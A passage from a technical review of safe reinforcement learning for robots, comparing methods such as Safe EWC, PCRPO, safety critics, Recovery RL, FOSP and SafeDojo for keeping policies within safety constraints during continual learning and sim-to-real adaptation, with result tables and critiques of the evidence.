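Neither formula includes cost. The importance Fᵢ reflects which weights the old policy's actions depended on, whether or not those actions were safe. If a robot broke the speed limit throughout the old task, EWC will protect that behavior.

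### Two variants that include cost

Coursey and colleagues propose two ways to account for safety. One, Safe EWC, trains with PPO and the EWC penalty, but subtracts 5 from the reward for each unit of cost. HalfCheetah's reward is roughly its speed, so it earns about 3.2 per step at the speed limit. At twice that speed it would earn 6.4 and lose 5, leaving 1.4, which is less than it earns at the limit.

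Cost-Fisher EWC changes the importances but leaves the reward unchanged. It divides each recorded step's contribution to Fᵢ by 1 + cₙ, where cₙ is the cost at that step. This weakens the penalty for changing weights that mattered mostly for costly actions, so later training can change them more easily. On the running robots, cₙ is either 0 or 1, so each contribution is either unchanged or halved. If the old policy was speeding at every recorded step, all the importances are halved, which is the same as running ordinary EWC with half the λ. Weakening the penalty also does not train the robot to slow down.

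### Reward, forgetting and cost

Coursey and colleagues measure forgetting as the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, averaged over 20 episodes. They normalise this drop by dividing it by the reward gained during training. If a robot's reward rose from 0 to 2,000 in training and is 1,400 when it returns to the task, its normalised forgetting is 0.3. For the arm, they use success rate instead of reward.

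They have no matching measure for safety. Total cost adds up the costs recorded while the robot trains on a task and divides by the number of visits, so it mixes what the robot remembered with what it had to relearn. The totals are also hard to read as counts of violations. Plain PPO's total of 20,007 on the intact HalfCheetah would then mean violations in only 2% of a visit's million steps, which is surprisingly few for a policy with no reason to obey the limit. The totals are best used to compare methods on the same benchmark.

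The table gives averages over all tasks with standard deviations over five random seeds. For the arm, the spread also includes differences between the three tasks. Coursey and colleagues give no spread for normalised forgetting.

| Benchmark | Method | Final reward or success | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 2,079 ± 559 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 |
| | CPO | 1,536 ± 120 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 |
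| | PPO+EWC | 2,037 ± 556 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 |
| | Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 ± 610 | 0.221 | 6,294 ± 3,417 |
| | Safe EWC | 1,631 ± 241 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 |
| Ant | PPO | 3,282 ± 414 | 0.022 | 9,181 ± 3,031 |
| | CPO | 2,709 ± 118 | 0.303 | 886 ± 86 |
| | PPO+EWC | 3,645 ± 332 | 0.008 | 11,062 ± 2,273 |
| | Cost-Fisher EWC | 3,740 ± 266 | 0.006 | 11,209 ± 1,457 |
| | Safe EWC | 2,690 ± 72 | 0.051 | 312 ± 66 |
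| Arm | PPO | 0.89 ± 0.17 | 0.440 | 112,210 ± 245,724 |
| | CPO | 0.85 ± 0.24 | 0.560 | 68,818 ± 92,071 |
| | PPO+EWC | 0.88 ± 0.17 | 0.366 | 130,253 ± 207,225 |
| | Cost-Fisher EWC | 0.79 ± 0.19 | 0.510 | 126,259 ± 251,985 |
| | Safe EWC | 0.14 ± 0.24 | 0.070 | 25,014 ± 23,110 |

Protecting important weights did little for safety by itself. Compared with plain PPO, PPO+EWC had 13% less safety cost on HalfCheetah, 20% more on Ant and 16% more on the arm, but the spreads are too wide for these differences to mean much. Cost-Fisher EWC's cost was within about 3% of PPO+EWC's on all three robots. Safe EWC, which adds only the penalty on reward, had 94% less cost than PPO+EWC on HalfCheetah, 97% less on Ant and 81% less on the arm.

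Coursey and colleagues never ran the penalty without EWC, so their experiments don't establish that EWC helped the robot remember the speed limit. The penalty alone may explain the result. On HalfCheetah, forgetting of the task was 0.242 both with and without EWC. In 2025, Coursey and colleagues had tried values of λ, which sets the strength of EWC, from 0.5 to 100 on the same robot. Every value gave less forgetting than plain PPO, but larger values did not reliably give less than smaller ones.

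They tested one other variant, which added the cost penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. They report far more violations and suggest that the cost term was too weak. But the published figures for this variant match those of PPO+EWC to the last digit. A recorded cost doesn't vary with the weights, so adding it to the loss contributes no gradient, and the run should give the same results as PPO+EWC.

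Results for single tasks can also be unstable. On HalfCheetah without its front leg, Safe EWC's total cost rose from 17 ± 20 in the 2025 experiments to 359 ± 613 in the 2026 experiments, while CPO's fell from 630 ± 299 to 39 ± 39. Coursey and colleagues had retuned the methods in between, which was enough to reverse the ranking.

### A policy that was safe to begin with

PPO+EWC is a poor test of whether EWC can preserve a constraint, because its policies never learned one. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) ran a fairer test in *SafeAdapt*, though in small grid games rather than on robots. In one game, Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a 4×4 grid to a goal while avoiding holes in the ice. The researchers started with a policy that chose a safe move on every square next to a hole, then trained it on a second grid with the holes in different places.

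All the methods they compared learned the second grid perfectly. Back on the first grid, only 10% of episodes were still safe after plain PPO training, compared with 60% after EWC. The standard deviation for EWC is 0.49, which matches six safe runs and four unsafe ones out of ten, so EWC helped a good deal on average but failed completely in some runs. Anisimov and colleagues explain that a strong enough reward can override a soft penalty, just as the steeper loss stretched the spring in the two-weight example.

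Their own method, SafeAdapt, sets hard limits on the weights instead of a spring-like pull. It calculates a range for each weight so that any combination of values within the ranges provably gives a safe move on every dangerous square. After each update, it moves any weight that has left its range back inside. All episodes on the old grid stayed safe. However, developers need a complete list of dangerous states, with the unsafe actions marked in each, to calculate the ranges. That is feasible for a grid but hardly for a robot with cameras. The guarantee also covers only the old task, so the agent could still learn to fall into holes on the new one.

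In the second game, an agent collects apples and must avoid poisoned ones. Every method completed all its episodes on the old task safely. Yet after plain PPO or EWC training, the policy chose an unsafe move in about 7% of the dangerous states. The episodes stayed safe because its usual route didn't pass through those states. A developer who counts violations after fine-tuning could miss this damage until something pushes the robot off its route.

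### The spike when the task changes

In the simulated robot experiments, CPO offers the better evidence on remembering because it does train with a constraint. Coursey and colleagues plotted its constraint cost around each change in the arm's task. Violations jumped when the arm first moved from the tap to the button, and again when it returned to the button later in the sequence. The rule about the mug stayed the same throughout, and Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO catastrophically forgets its adherence to the constraint when the reward changes.

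The first jump may have come from states the policy had never learned to handle rather than from forgetting, because reaching for a button takes the arm past the mug in ways that turning off a tap does not. The second jump is harder to explain this way, because CPO had already trained on the button for 2 million steps under the same limit. It had since trained for 4 million steps on the drawer and the tap, so forgetting is the more likely cause.

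Even so, CPO may have forgotten the task and the constraint together. Its success rate fell by 0.24 ± 0.38 on returning to the button and by 0.81 ± 0.15 on returning to the drawer. An arm that can no longer reach the button will also take a different path around the mug. Coursey and colleagues could measure forgetting of the constraint directly by applying their forgetting formula to cost. They would run the arm for 20 episodes on its return, before any further training, and subtract the cost at the end of the last visit from the cost in those episodes. Episodes in which the arm still pushes the button would be the most informative.

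On the running robots, all the methods broke the speed limit more often just after the robot's body changed. Some of this increase may not be due to forgetting, since motor commands that move a damaged HalfCheetah at a permitted speed may drive the intact one over the limit.

CPO also isn't typical of constrained methods. CPPO-PID, a Lagrangian method whose multiplier also responds to how fast cost is rising, had a normalised forgetting of 0.242 on HalfCheetah, the same as plain PPO and less than half CPO's. Its total cost was 577 ± 281, close to CPO's. Constrained training therefore doesn't in itself make a policy forget more.

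### An arm that seldom finishes its task

Safe EWC showed no such spike on the arm, but it solved only 14% of the tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. It may have avoided tipping the mug over because the arm rarely reached past it. The results for single tasks make this explanation more likely. On the tap and the drawer, Safe EWC's costs were low, at 16,750 ± 4,496 and 16,121 ± 13,977, but its success rates were 3% and 0%. On the button, the task it completed most often, its success rate was 39% and its cost was 42,172 ± 30,739. CPO and plain PPO both succeeded every time on the button, with costs of 8,388 ± 14,744 and 4,296 ± 6,958. Safe EWC was apparently less safe on that task than plain PPO, which has no penalty.

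Safe EWC did better on the running robots. On the intact HalfCheetah, it earned more reward than CPO (2,450 against 2,076) with about half the cost, so its low cost there can't come from standing still. The result on Ant is more ambiguous. Final rewards were almost equal, but total cost covers all of training, and Coursey and colleagues noted in 2025 that Safe EWC took several million steps to learn to move fast enough to break the limit.

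The size of the penalty probably explains much of the failure on the arm. The value of 5, set in 2025, came from dividing the highest reward on the running robots by the highest cost. It was also used for the arm, where the cost of a single step can be 90 instead of 1. A fallen mug therefore takes 450 off the reward at every step, which could easily teach the arm to stay away. Achiam and colleagues had the same problem in 2017 with a simulated ant that earned reward for running in a circle. With a fixed penalty of 1, the ant committed many violations, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

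The constrained methods have a similar mismatch. Coursey and colleagues set their cost limit to 25 on every benchmark, reasoning that a tilt of 25 degrees should be tolerable. But the limit applies to the total cost over an episode, so a runner can speed for 25 steps before reaching it, whereas an arm reaches it in a single step with the mug tilted 25 degrees. This may be why CPPO-PID and the ordinary Lagrangian version of PPO solved only 1% and 12% of the arm tasks. Since nobody tuned the penalty or the limit to the mug, the poor results don't prove that safety and skill are incompatible on the arm tasks.

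### How far the results carry

Coursey and colleagues treat safety as a soft constraint, and point out that a hard one would require a policy never to forget safety-critical behaviour. None of their methods comes close to meeting that requirement. With only five seeds, a single bad run can also dominate an average. Plain PPO's cost on the tap, for example, was 289,831 ± 362,416.

Their networks have layers of 32 to 128 neurons and were trained entirely in simulation. Large pretrained policies may forget less because they have more spare capacity, or forget more because they start fine-tuning with such a broad range of skills. EWC would also need a lot of memory at that scale, because it stores an old value and an importance for every weight, or 14 billion extra numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters.

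EWC also requires the point where one task ends and the next begins to be specified, because that is when it saves the weights and their importances. Coursey and colleagues specify this point, which is reasonable when a robot has just lost a leg. But when a motor wears slowly, there is no clear point to specify. By the time anyone notices the change, training may already have altered the weights that kept the robot within its limits, and EWC would then protect the altered weights.

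## A KUKA arm adapted from simulation to the real machine

Coursey and colleagues always combined their cost penalty with elastic weight consolidation, which keeps a policy near its old weights. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski and colleagues (2025) tested each method alone and both together on a physical robot. They trained a policy for a KUKA arm in simulation, moved it to the real arm and continued training there. The safety constraint was to keep the joints from reaching their limits, the angles past which they should not turn.

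### Training under randomised physics

Domain randomisation is the usual way to prepare a policy for the sim-to-real gap. The simulator draws a set of physical values, such as masses, friction, motor strength and sensor delay, from ranges that the developers chose, and redraws them throughout training. The policy usually gets no direct reading of these values, so it has to find movements that work across the whole range. If ξ stands for one set of values and f_ξ for the dynamics they produce, the constrained version of the problem is

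maximise E_ξ[J_r(π, f_ξ)] subject to E_ξ[J_c(π, f_ξ)] ≤ b

The average over ξ is a weakness. Suppose b is 0.1 and the policy has a cost of 0 under nine sets of values and 1 under a tenth. It meets the limit exactly, but if the real robot resembles the tenth set, its cost will be ten times the limit. This underestimation is the subject of work by As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, who prove an upper bound on the real cost:

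J_c(real) ≤ E_ξ[J_c(simulated)] + γL/(1 − γ) · E_ξ[D]

D is the average distance between the next state in simulation and the next state in reality, and L describes how steeply future cost changes between states. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the fraction γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so a small error at each step can add a lot of cost.

Tests on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 confirmed this. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real robots, and the car often overshot its target. As and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the cost wherever differently randomised simulators predict different next states. The resulting policies stayed within the limit in five trials with the car and ten with the Go1, without any real training data. Josifovski and colleagues instead use data from the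 real arm, so the policy has to stay safe while it is still learning.

### An update rule with three zones

For this they use an algorithm called PCRPO, which Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It has no multiplier to weigh cost against reward. Before each update it compares the measured cost with the limit b, widened by a margin above (h⁺) and a margin below (h⁻, a negative number), and then picks one of three updates:

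- If the cost is above b + h⁺, the update only lowers cost.
- If the cost is between b + h⁻ and b + h⁺, the update uses both reward and cost.
- If the cost is below b + h⁻, the update only raises reward.

An earlier algorithm, CRPO, had no middle zone. It switched abruptly between reward and cost updates at the limit b, so a policy near b could swing back and forth, with each reward update undoing the last cost update. On the KUKA arm, the margins shrink to zero as training goes on. In Gu and colleagues' simulated walking task, shrinking the margins this way let the cost settle at the limit.

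In the middle zone, the algorithm computes two directions in which it could move the weights: g_r, which raises reward fastest, and g_c, which lowers cost fastest. If the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, it takes their average. If the angle is larger, each direction partly undoes the other, and the algorithm first removes the conflicting part from both:

g_r⁺ = g_r − (g_r · g_c / |g_c|²) g_c

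g_c⁺ = g_c − (g_c · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

It then moves the weights along the average of g_r⁺ and g_c⁺.

Suppose a policy has only two weights. Raising the first makes the arm faster, and raising the second makes it brake earlier. Let g_r = (4, 0), since speed increases reward, and g_c = (−1, 1), since moving more slowly and braking earlier both lower cost. The product g_r · g_c is −4, so the two conflict. Their plain average is (1.5, 0.5), and its product with g_c is −1, so this update would increase the cost. With the projection, g_r⁺ = (4, 0) + 2(−1, 1) = (2, 2) and g_c⁺ = (−1, 1) + ¼(4, 0) = (0, 1), and their average is (1, 1.5). Its product with g_r is 4 and its product with g_c is 0.5, so a small step makes the arm both faster and earlier to brake, which raises reward and lowers cost.

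This works only for small steps and accurate gradients. If g_r and g_c point in exactly opposite directions, both projections are zero and the policy stops learning. Gu and colleagues also warn that noisy gradient estimates can keep such methods from converging. That is a bigger problem on a real arm, which produces far less data than a simulator. They left safety out of the first 640,000 steps in several simulated tasks to encourage exploration, which would be irresponsible on hardware.

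### Five versions of one policy

Josifovski and colleagues compared the unadapted policy with four ways of training it further on the real arm. Two used reward alone and two used the safe update rule. In each pair, one method let the weights change freely and the other used elastic weight consolidation to keep them near their pretrained values.

| Version | Cost used during adaptation? | Held near pretrained weights? | Result on the real arm |
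|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer | No adaptation | Unchanged | Reached joint limits on some targets |
| Reward only | No | No | Sped up, overshot, did not recover |
| Reward only, held near | No | Yes | Sped up, overshot, did not recover |
| Safe | Yes | No | Overfitted to the current target |
| Safe, held near | Yes | Yes | Adapted with less risk and kept its general skill |

In the first row, the zero-shot policy reached joint limits before any fine-tuning, probably because the real arm's dynamics differ from the simulated ones. Adaptation therefore had a fault to correct, and a method that perfectly preserved the pretrained behaviour would have preserved that fault too.

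Both reward-only versions made the problem worse in the same way. Speed is risky near a joint limit because a joint's stopping angle grows with the square of its speed. A joint with moment of inertia I, turning at speed ω and braking with torque τ, turns a further Iω²/(2τ) radians before it stops. With an inertia of 2 kg m² and a braking torque of 10 newton metres, a joint needs about 6 degrees to stop from 1 radian per second and about 23 degrees from 2 radians per second.

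The simulator may also model the arm less accurately at higher speeds. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes a care robot called AIREC that learned in simulation to move a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Its simulated and real torques and joint positions diverged more as the joints turned faster, partly because the simulator used an idealised motor controller, while the real one followed equations that the developers did not know exactly. A reward-only policy that speeds up could therefore be operating where its simulated training was least accurate.

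Staying near the pretrained weights did not help, which is more surprising because those weights came from training with safety in mind. But a strong enough reward can override the weight penalty, as in Anisimov and colleagues' grid game, and a small change in the weights can also cause a large change in speed. Other ways of limiting an update, such as low-rank adaptation, have the same problem because they restrict how the policy can change without ruling out dangerous changes.

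The safe version without the weight penalty adapted to the target it was practising on but lost some of its ability to reach others. In simulation, an update can draw on thousands of targets and sets of physical values at once, which keeps a policy general, but one real arm practises on one target at a time. The cost term helps keep the arm within its joint limits, while the weight penalty helps preserve its range of skills. Josifovski and colleagues can support this division because they tested the method with and without each part, in all four combinations.

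The combined method reduces violations but does not rule them out. PCRPO reacts to recorded cost, so it can only correct a dangerous tendency after the arm has shown it, which may not happen in a small batch of episodes. A policy that hits a joint limit in one episode out of ten has a 35% chance of completing ten episodes without a violation. After such a batch, with a limit of zero and margins already shrunk to nothing, the algorithm would raise reward alone, the kind of training that made the other versions speed up.

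Joint limits are also easy to train on, because the arm continuously measures its own joint angles. Including excessive force on an object or a near miss with a person in the cost function would require extra sensors.

### Grasping one object

In a second task, the arm had to grasp an object. Adaptation with the full method raised the success rate on the real robot from 20% to 60% and improved the average cost from −0.1 to 0, the best possible value because costs are reported as negative numbers. Success and safety improved together, which suggests that the mismatch between simulation and reality caused both the joint-limit violations and the failed grasps.

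The grasping test shows that the method can work on a second task, but the evidence is thin and doesn't establish how safe the adapted arm is. The object stayed in one position, so the test can't show whether the adapted policy would grasp it elsewhere, even though overfitting to one target had been a problem in the reaching task. There were also few trials. If each rate came from ten attempts, success rose from two grasps to six, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time even if adaptation had no effect. Ten attempts without a violation would still be compatible with a true violation rate as high as 26%.

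### When the arm falls outside the randomised range

The method assumes that the real robot's physical properties fall within the range used in simulation. Otherwise, the pretrained policy may not be safe enough to start practising on the real arm, and the penalty may pull the weights towards values that don't suit that arm. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), randomisation can help when the real system falls within or near the trained variations, but guarantees nothing beyond them.

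A new tool can easily break the assumption. For the joint in the earlier example, turning about a vertical axis so that gravity has no effect, a 3-kilogram tool mounted 0.8 metres away adds 1.92 kg m² of inertia. The stopping angle at 1 radian per second then rises from about 6 degrees to 11, so a policy that always began to brake 8 degrees before the limit would now hit it. The policy's weights have not changed, and keeping them closer to their pretrained values during adaptation would only make the late braking harder to unlearn.

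Randomising over a wider range can cover the real conditions but still produce a poor policy. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, mounted 15 kilograms on a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kilograms. A policy trained for extra loads of −1 to 3 kilograms failed all five real trials. They also trained a policy for loads of up to 20 kilograms, which covered the new weight. In simulation, this policy kept its balance by walking on its knees, which they counted as failure in every case. A policy trained to cope with every load may learn a movement that is tolerable under all of them without being useful under any.

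Even a load inside the randomised training range can push a robot past its physical limits. In *HLO-AMP* (2026), a robot carried a 7-kilogram box, at the edge of that range. It held on to the box, but three joints exceeded their effort limits during a period of about 11 seconds. Sustained operation at that level leads to thermal shutdown. A developer therefore has to check separately whether the motors can bear the loads used in training.

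Some differences between simulation and reality don't correspond to any value that the developers randomised. In *Collective Learning for Unified Robotic Manipulation via Predictive Dynamics Adaptation*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) transferred a policy trained in simulation to a real KUKA arm without further training. It opened a drawer in 14 of 20 attempts. The real drawer, unlike the simulated one, tilted slightly downwards when the arm pulled it, and wider ranges for mass and friction would not have prepared the policy for this. In failed attempts, the arm followed the tilt, hit the table and triggered its safety limits.

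Another remedy is to measure the new conditions and adapt to them. Dai and colleagues recorded about 30 minutes of movement under the new load, using 20 versions of the policy from different stages of training. They trained a neural network to predict the robot's motion, then fine-tuned the policy on its predictions. The fine-tuned policy succeeded in 80% of the real trials. But collecting the data meant running the overloaded robot, and Dai and colleagues name safer data collection as future work. Their fine-tuning also had no cost limit, only fixed penalties for things like high torque and unwanted contact, and they don't report a count of violations on the real robot.

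Measurements of the conditions can be wrong. In a simulated test on a slippery floor, Dai and colleagues also tried a standard method that estimates physical values from recorded motion. The true friction coefficient was 0.25, below the narrow training range of 0.4 to 1.2, but the estimate was 0.89, near the middle of that range. A developer relying on this estimate would have concluded that the pretrained policy suited the floor. The policy trained on the estimate failed every time.

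Josifovski and colleagues' method cannot automatically detect when the robot has left the range, so a person has to decide when to adapt. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, automated this step on a one-tenth-scale model car. A network predicts the next 15 steps, and fine-tuning starts when the prediction error or the error in expected reward moves more than three standard deviations from its usual value. When they moved the car's policy from simulation to the real track, the error rose sharply at once, but the car still crashed before it had adapted. It needed about eight minutes of further training to drive stably.

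They then pulled socks over the rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car occasionally spun out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, yet the average prediction error hardly changed. The error for turning speed had a clear peak, but averaging over all the sensor readings hid it. Averaging could also hide the effect of a heavier tool on an arm if the tool mainly affected one joint, and the first clear sign might then be that joint reaching its limit.

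## Safety critics and world models carried over to a new task

Josifovski and colleagues' robot arm had to violate its limits on real hardware before their algorithm could correct it. An older approach tries to avoid such violations. The robot learns once what leads to accidents, in a setting where failures do little harm, and reuses that knowledge when its task changes. For example, a walking robot that has learned which movements make it fall should not need to fall again to learn a faster gait.

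### A critic that predicts failure

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, pretrained a safety critic and reused it while the robot learned a harder task. The developer supplies only an indicator I(s), which is 1 if the robot has failed in state s, for instance by falling, and 0 otherwise. The critic estimates the discounted probability of failure after taking action a in state s:

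Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and γ is the discount factor. If the robot has already failed, Q is 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise, the current risk is the average risk at the next step, multiplied by γ. Training therefore propagates risk from a fall back to the steps that led to it.

During fine-tuning, the robot samples several actions from its policy, discards those with a risk above a threshold ε, and chooses among the rest. Suppose a gripper is near a glass, γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.2. A fast reach hits the glass on the next step with probability 0.3 and otherwise leads to a state with a risk of 0.1. Its risk is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.333, so the robot discards it. A slow reach hits the glass with probability 0.02, so its risk is 0.9 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.106, and it passes. If ε were 0.05, both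 would exceed the threshold, and the robot would take the slow reach because it is less risky. As with a discounted cost limit, later collisions count for less. An action that leads to a certain collision 16 steps away has a risk of only 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19, so it would pass at ε = 0.2.

A safety critic's estimate of danger depends on what the robot does next, so a critic trained on a clumsy policy's data would rate even careful actions as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on data from a policy whose actions it already filters. During fine-tuning, they keep the critic fixed and change only the policy.

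The experiments used three simulated settings. A small four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. It fell in about 5% of episodes while learning, and a robot without the critic fell about three times as often. A five-fingered hand learned to turn a cube further than before and dropped it less often than with any other method tested, though an unconstrained policy became better at turning it. In the simplest test, a point had to reach a goal past two lava pits. At ε = 0.05 it took the longer route around them, and at ε = 0.2 it went between them. None of these tests changed the robot's body, and the new tasks were harder versions of the old ones.

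Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy the robot uses during fine-tuning stays below the risk threshold, but only under assumptions that they don't claim hold in their experiments. The critic must be exactly right, the pretraining data must cover every state and action that fine-tuning reaches, and from every safe state there must be an action that leads to another safe state. A robot moving fast two centimetres from a wall breaks the last assumption, since it hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. The dynamics must also be unchanged wherever safety is at stake, because the critic averages over next states in the pretraining environment.

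### Recovery RL and the use of recorded violations

In *Learning to be Safe*, one policy has to pursue the task and stay below the risk threshold. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses two policies. The task policy only maximises reward. If the critic rates the task policy's proposed action above the threshold, a recovery policy trained only to reduce risk acts instead. Both the critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded violations, which the researchers collected, for example, by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle.

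If the task policy proposes a dangerous move and the recovery policy replaces it, the task policy could learn from an outcome that its own action didn't produce. The algorithm therefore stores each outcome with the proposed action, so the task policy learns what happens when it proposes that action. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations during learning. In six simulated settings, their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. They also tested the method on a da Vinci surgical research arm, which had to come within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The ratio in that test was about three times as high, over three runs. Several of the competing methods used the same pretrained critic, so the improvement came from how the robot used it.

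Their tests most relevant to reuse involved one simulated task, pulling a block out from among others without toppling any. Performance collapsed without pretraining on violations, though 1,000 recorded steps worked about as well as 20,000. It fell much less when they pretrained the critic and recovery policy but stopped updating them during the task. This supports freezing a critic as long as the surroundings stay the same, because the recorded violations came from the environment in which the robot then learned. In most of their tasks, when a violation happened, the critic had already flagged the danger and the recovery policy had taken control but could not get the robot out of it.

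### Backup policies and guides

A critic trained on a yes-or-no indicator learns nothing directly from a near miss, because passing a chair leg at 2 centimetres and passing it at 50 centimetres both count as 0. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) instead use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which scores how close the robot comes to failure and which Tayal and Nambi later adapted to VLAs. They found that their critic marked a thicker zone around obstacles as unsafe than the critics of Srinivasan and of Thananjeyan did, and that it led to significantly fewer violations.

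One robot navigates indoors from camera images, using a performance policy and a backup policy that takes over when the safety critic's value crosses a threshold. It trains first in a simple simulator and then in a more realistic "Lab" stage before entering real buildings. Both policies receive a random number or vector that selects among different ways around obstacles. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes Lab training as a search for the best of the skills the robot learned in simulation. This is a more limited change than ordinary fine-tuning, since it adjusts how often the robot uses each skill.

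The Lab stage also yields a statistical guarantee, using the PAC-Bayes framework. Hsu and colleagues report lower bounds of 70–90% on expected performance and safety in unseen environments. The guarantee assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as those in the Lab stage, so a bound calculated from furnished flats doesn't cover a warehouse. Even where it applies, a bound of 80% allows frequent failures. The researchers also ran a four-legged robot three times in each of ten real indoor spaces. These 30 runs support the approach but are far too few to check for rare accidents.

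*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) introduced the guide, a policy that learns to stay safe before there is any task reward and then helps a new "student" policy learn the task. The student needs the same actions as the guide and a way to translate its states into ones the guide can use. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) point out that such transfer was safe only if the new environment also preserved the safety-related dynamics.

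To relax that condition, they train the guide while something disturbs its actions, an approach they had outlined in *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (2024). A simple model shows why this can help. If a disturbance replaces action a with the worst available action a′ with probability α, the guide effectively trains under the dynamics

(1 − α) P(s′ | s, a) + α P(s′ | s, a′)

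where P gives the probabilities of the next state. Suppose that on a slippery floor, a command to turn left sends the robot straight ahead one time in ten. The guide has prepared for this if α is at least 0.1, because going straight was already one of its actions. But if a longer gripper catches on the edge of a table, no action in the old environment may have had that effect, and disturbing the actions would not prepare the guide for it. Zubia and colleagues report safe transfer under changed dynamics in their tests. As and colleagues note that robust methods with provable safety are difficult to scale, which matters for robots that work from images.

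### FOSP: a frozen policy and a learned world model

A robot with a world model can predict the results of actions before taking them. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin et al., 2024) trains a network to compress camera images into a compact internal state and to predict the next state, the reward and the cost from it. It then trains a policy on recorded data and on sequences that the network generates.

During this offline training, the algorithm estimates u, the probability that the policy will avoid every violation from a given state onwards. Much like Tayal and Nambi's method, it mainly pursues reward where u is high and lower cost where u is low. When a new task begins, it freezes the finished policy and starts a second one beside it. At each step both propose an action, and the algorithm scores each by its expected reward minus its expected cost, with both scaled to comparable ranges. It then picks one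 at random, favouring the higher score:

P(action k) ∝ exp(score k / α)

An action from the old policy with a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 0.1 scores 0.3, while one from the new policy with a reward of 0.7 and a cost of 0.5 scores 0.2. With α at 0.1, the robot takes the old policy's safer action about 73% of the time. The old policy, which is frozen, therefore gives the robot a fallback but does not prevent it from taking the new policy's action. The critics and the world model keep learning on the new task, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues freeze the critic and let the policy change.

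Cao and colleagues tested FOSP in simulation on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a robot navigates among hazards using small camera images. They recorded 600 trajectories per task, a third each from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy. After further training in the environment, FOSP's average safety cost was 0.54 per episode. It was 0.91 for a version of Recovery RL with a world model, 1.01 for the safe world-model method SafeDreamer and about 170 for DreamerV3, which ignores cost. FOSP's advantage over SafeDreamer comes from a single task, where FOSP's cost was 2.1 and SafeDreamer's was 4.5. On the other four, the averages were 0.15 for FOSP and 0.13 for SafeDreamer. FOSP earned more reward than SafeDreamer on all five tasks.

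The policy became too aggressive and often violated the constraint when the recorded data were mostly safe, and became too timid when they were mostly unsafe. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the world model, which predicts cost poorly when the data are unbalanced. Removing every collision from a dataset may therefore remove the examples the model needs to predict collisions.

FOSP was also tested on a real Franka arm, which had to reach a target in a 25-by-25-centimetre area without touching obstacles. The training data were 200 trajectories steered by a person, 50 of which included contact with an obstacle. The new tasks changed the shape of the obstacles, the shape of the target or the number of obstacles. The arm, camera and workspace stayed the same. Even so, before fine-tuning the policy hit an obstacle in 50%, 50% and 60% of tests on the three tasks, with 20 tests per task. Collision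 rates fell to 40%, 45% and 40% during fine-tuning and to 20%, 30% and 20% afterwards, while success rates rose from 20–40% to 50–65%.

Across all three tasks, collisions fell from 32 in 60 tests to 14 in 60, a drop too large to be explained by chance. But a policy trained to be safe hit something in about half of its tests when only the objects changed, and it still collided in about four tests out of ten while it adapted. Cao and colleagues report no comparison method on the real arm, so their results don't show that the frozen policy caused the improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning with a cost term might have done as well.

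### SafeDojo: practising in predicted video

*SafeDojo* moves nearly all of a 7-billion-parameter VLA's risky practice into a world model that predicts video. Given an image and the next eight actions, the world model generates eight future frames. One network classifies whether the frames show success. A much smaller network, the safety head, estimates the probability that each action will bring the robot into contact with an obstacle.

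The data come from SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a Franka arm moves household objects around an obstacle. For each of the benchmark's four suites of four tasks, the developers recorded 1,500 trajectories, half with collisions, and trained one world model and one safety head for all four tasks. The policy then makes 16 imagined attempts from the same starting image. GRPO, a relative of PPO, compares each attempt with the group's average, separately for reward and cost, and a Lagrange multiplier weighs the two.

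The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a brief collision isn't averaged away over a long attempt. If 16 steps of a 240-step attempt have a contact probability of 0.9 and the rest are at 0, the cost is 0.9, whereas the average over all steps would be 0.06.

The table compares SafeDojo with methods that started from the same VLA. In Level I the obstacle is near the target, as in training, and in Level II it is further away, on the arm's path. Safe success means completing the task without contact. The collision rates are averages over all 16 tasks.

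| Method | Level I safe success | Level I collisions | Level II safe success | Level II collisions | Real-arm safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 39.0% | 36.1% | 43.4% | 29.4% | 10% |
| AEGIS (run-time filter) | 28.5% | 18.5% | 30.5% | 11.5% | 16% |
| WMPO (world model, no constraint) | 44.9% | 35.6% | 46.1% | 31.8% | 18% |
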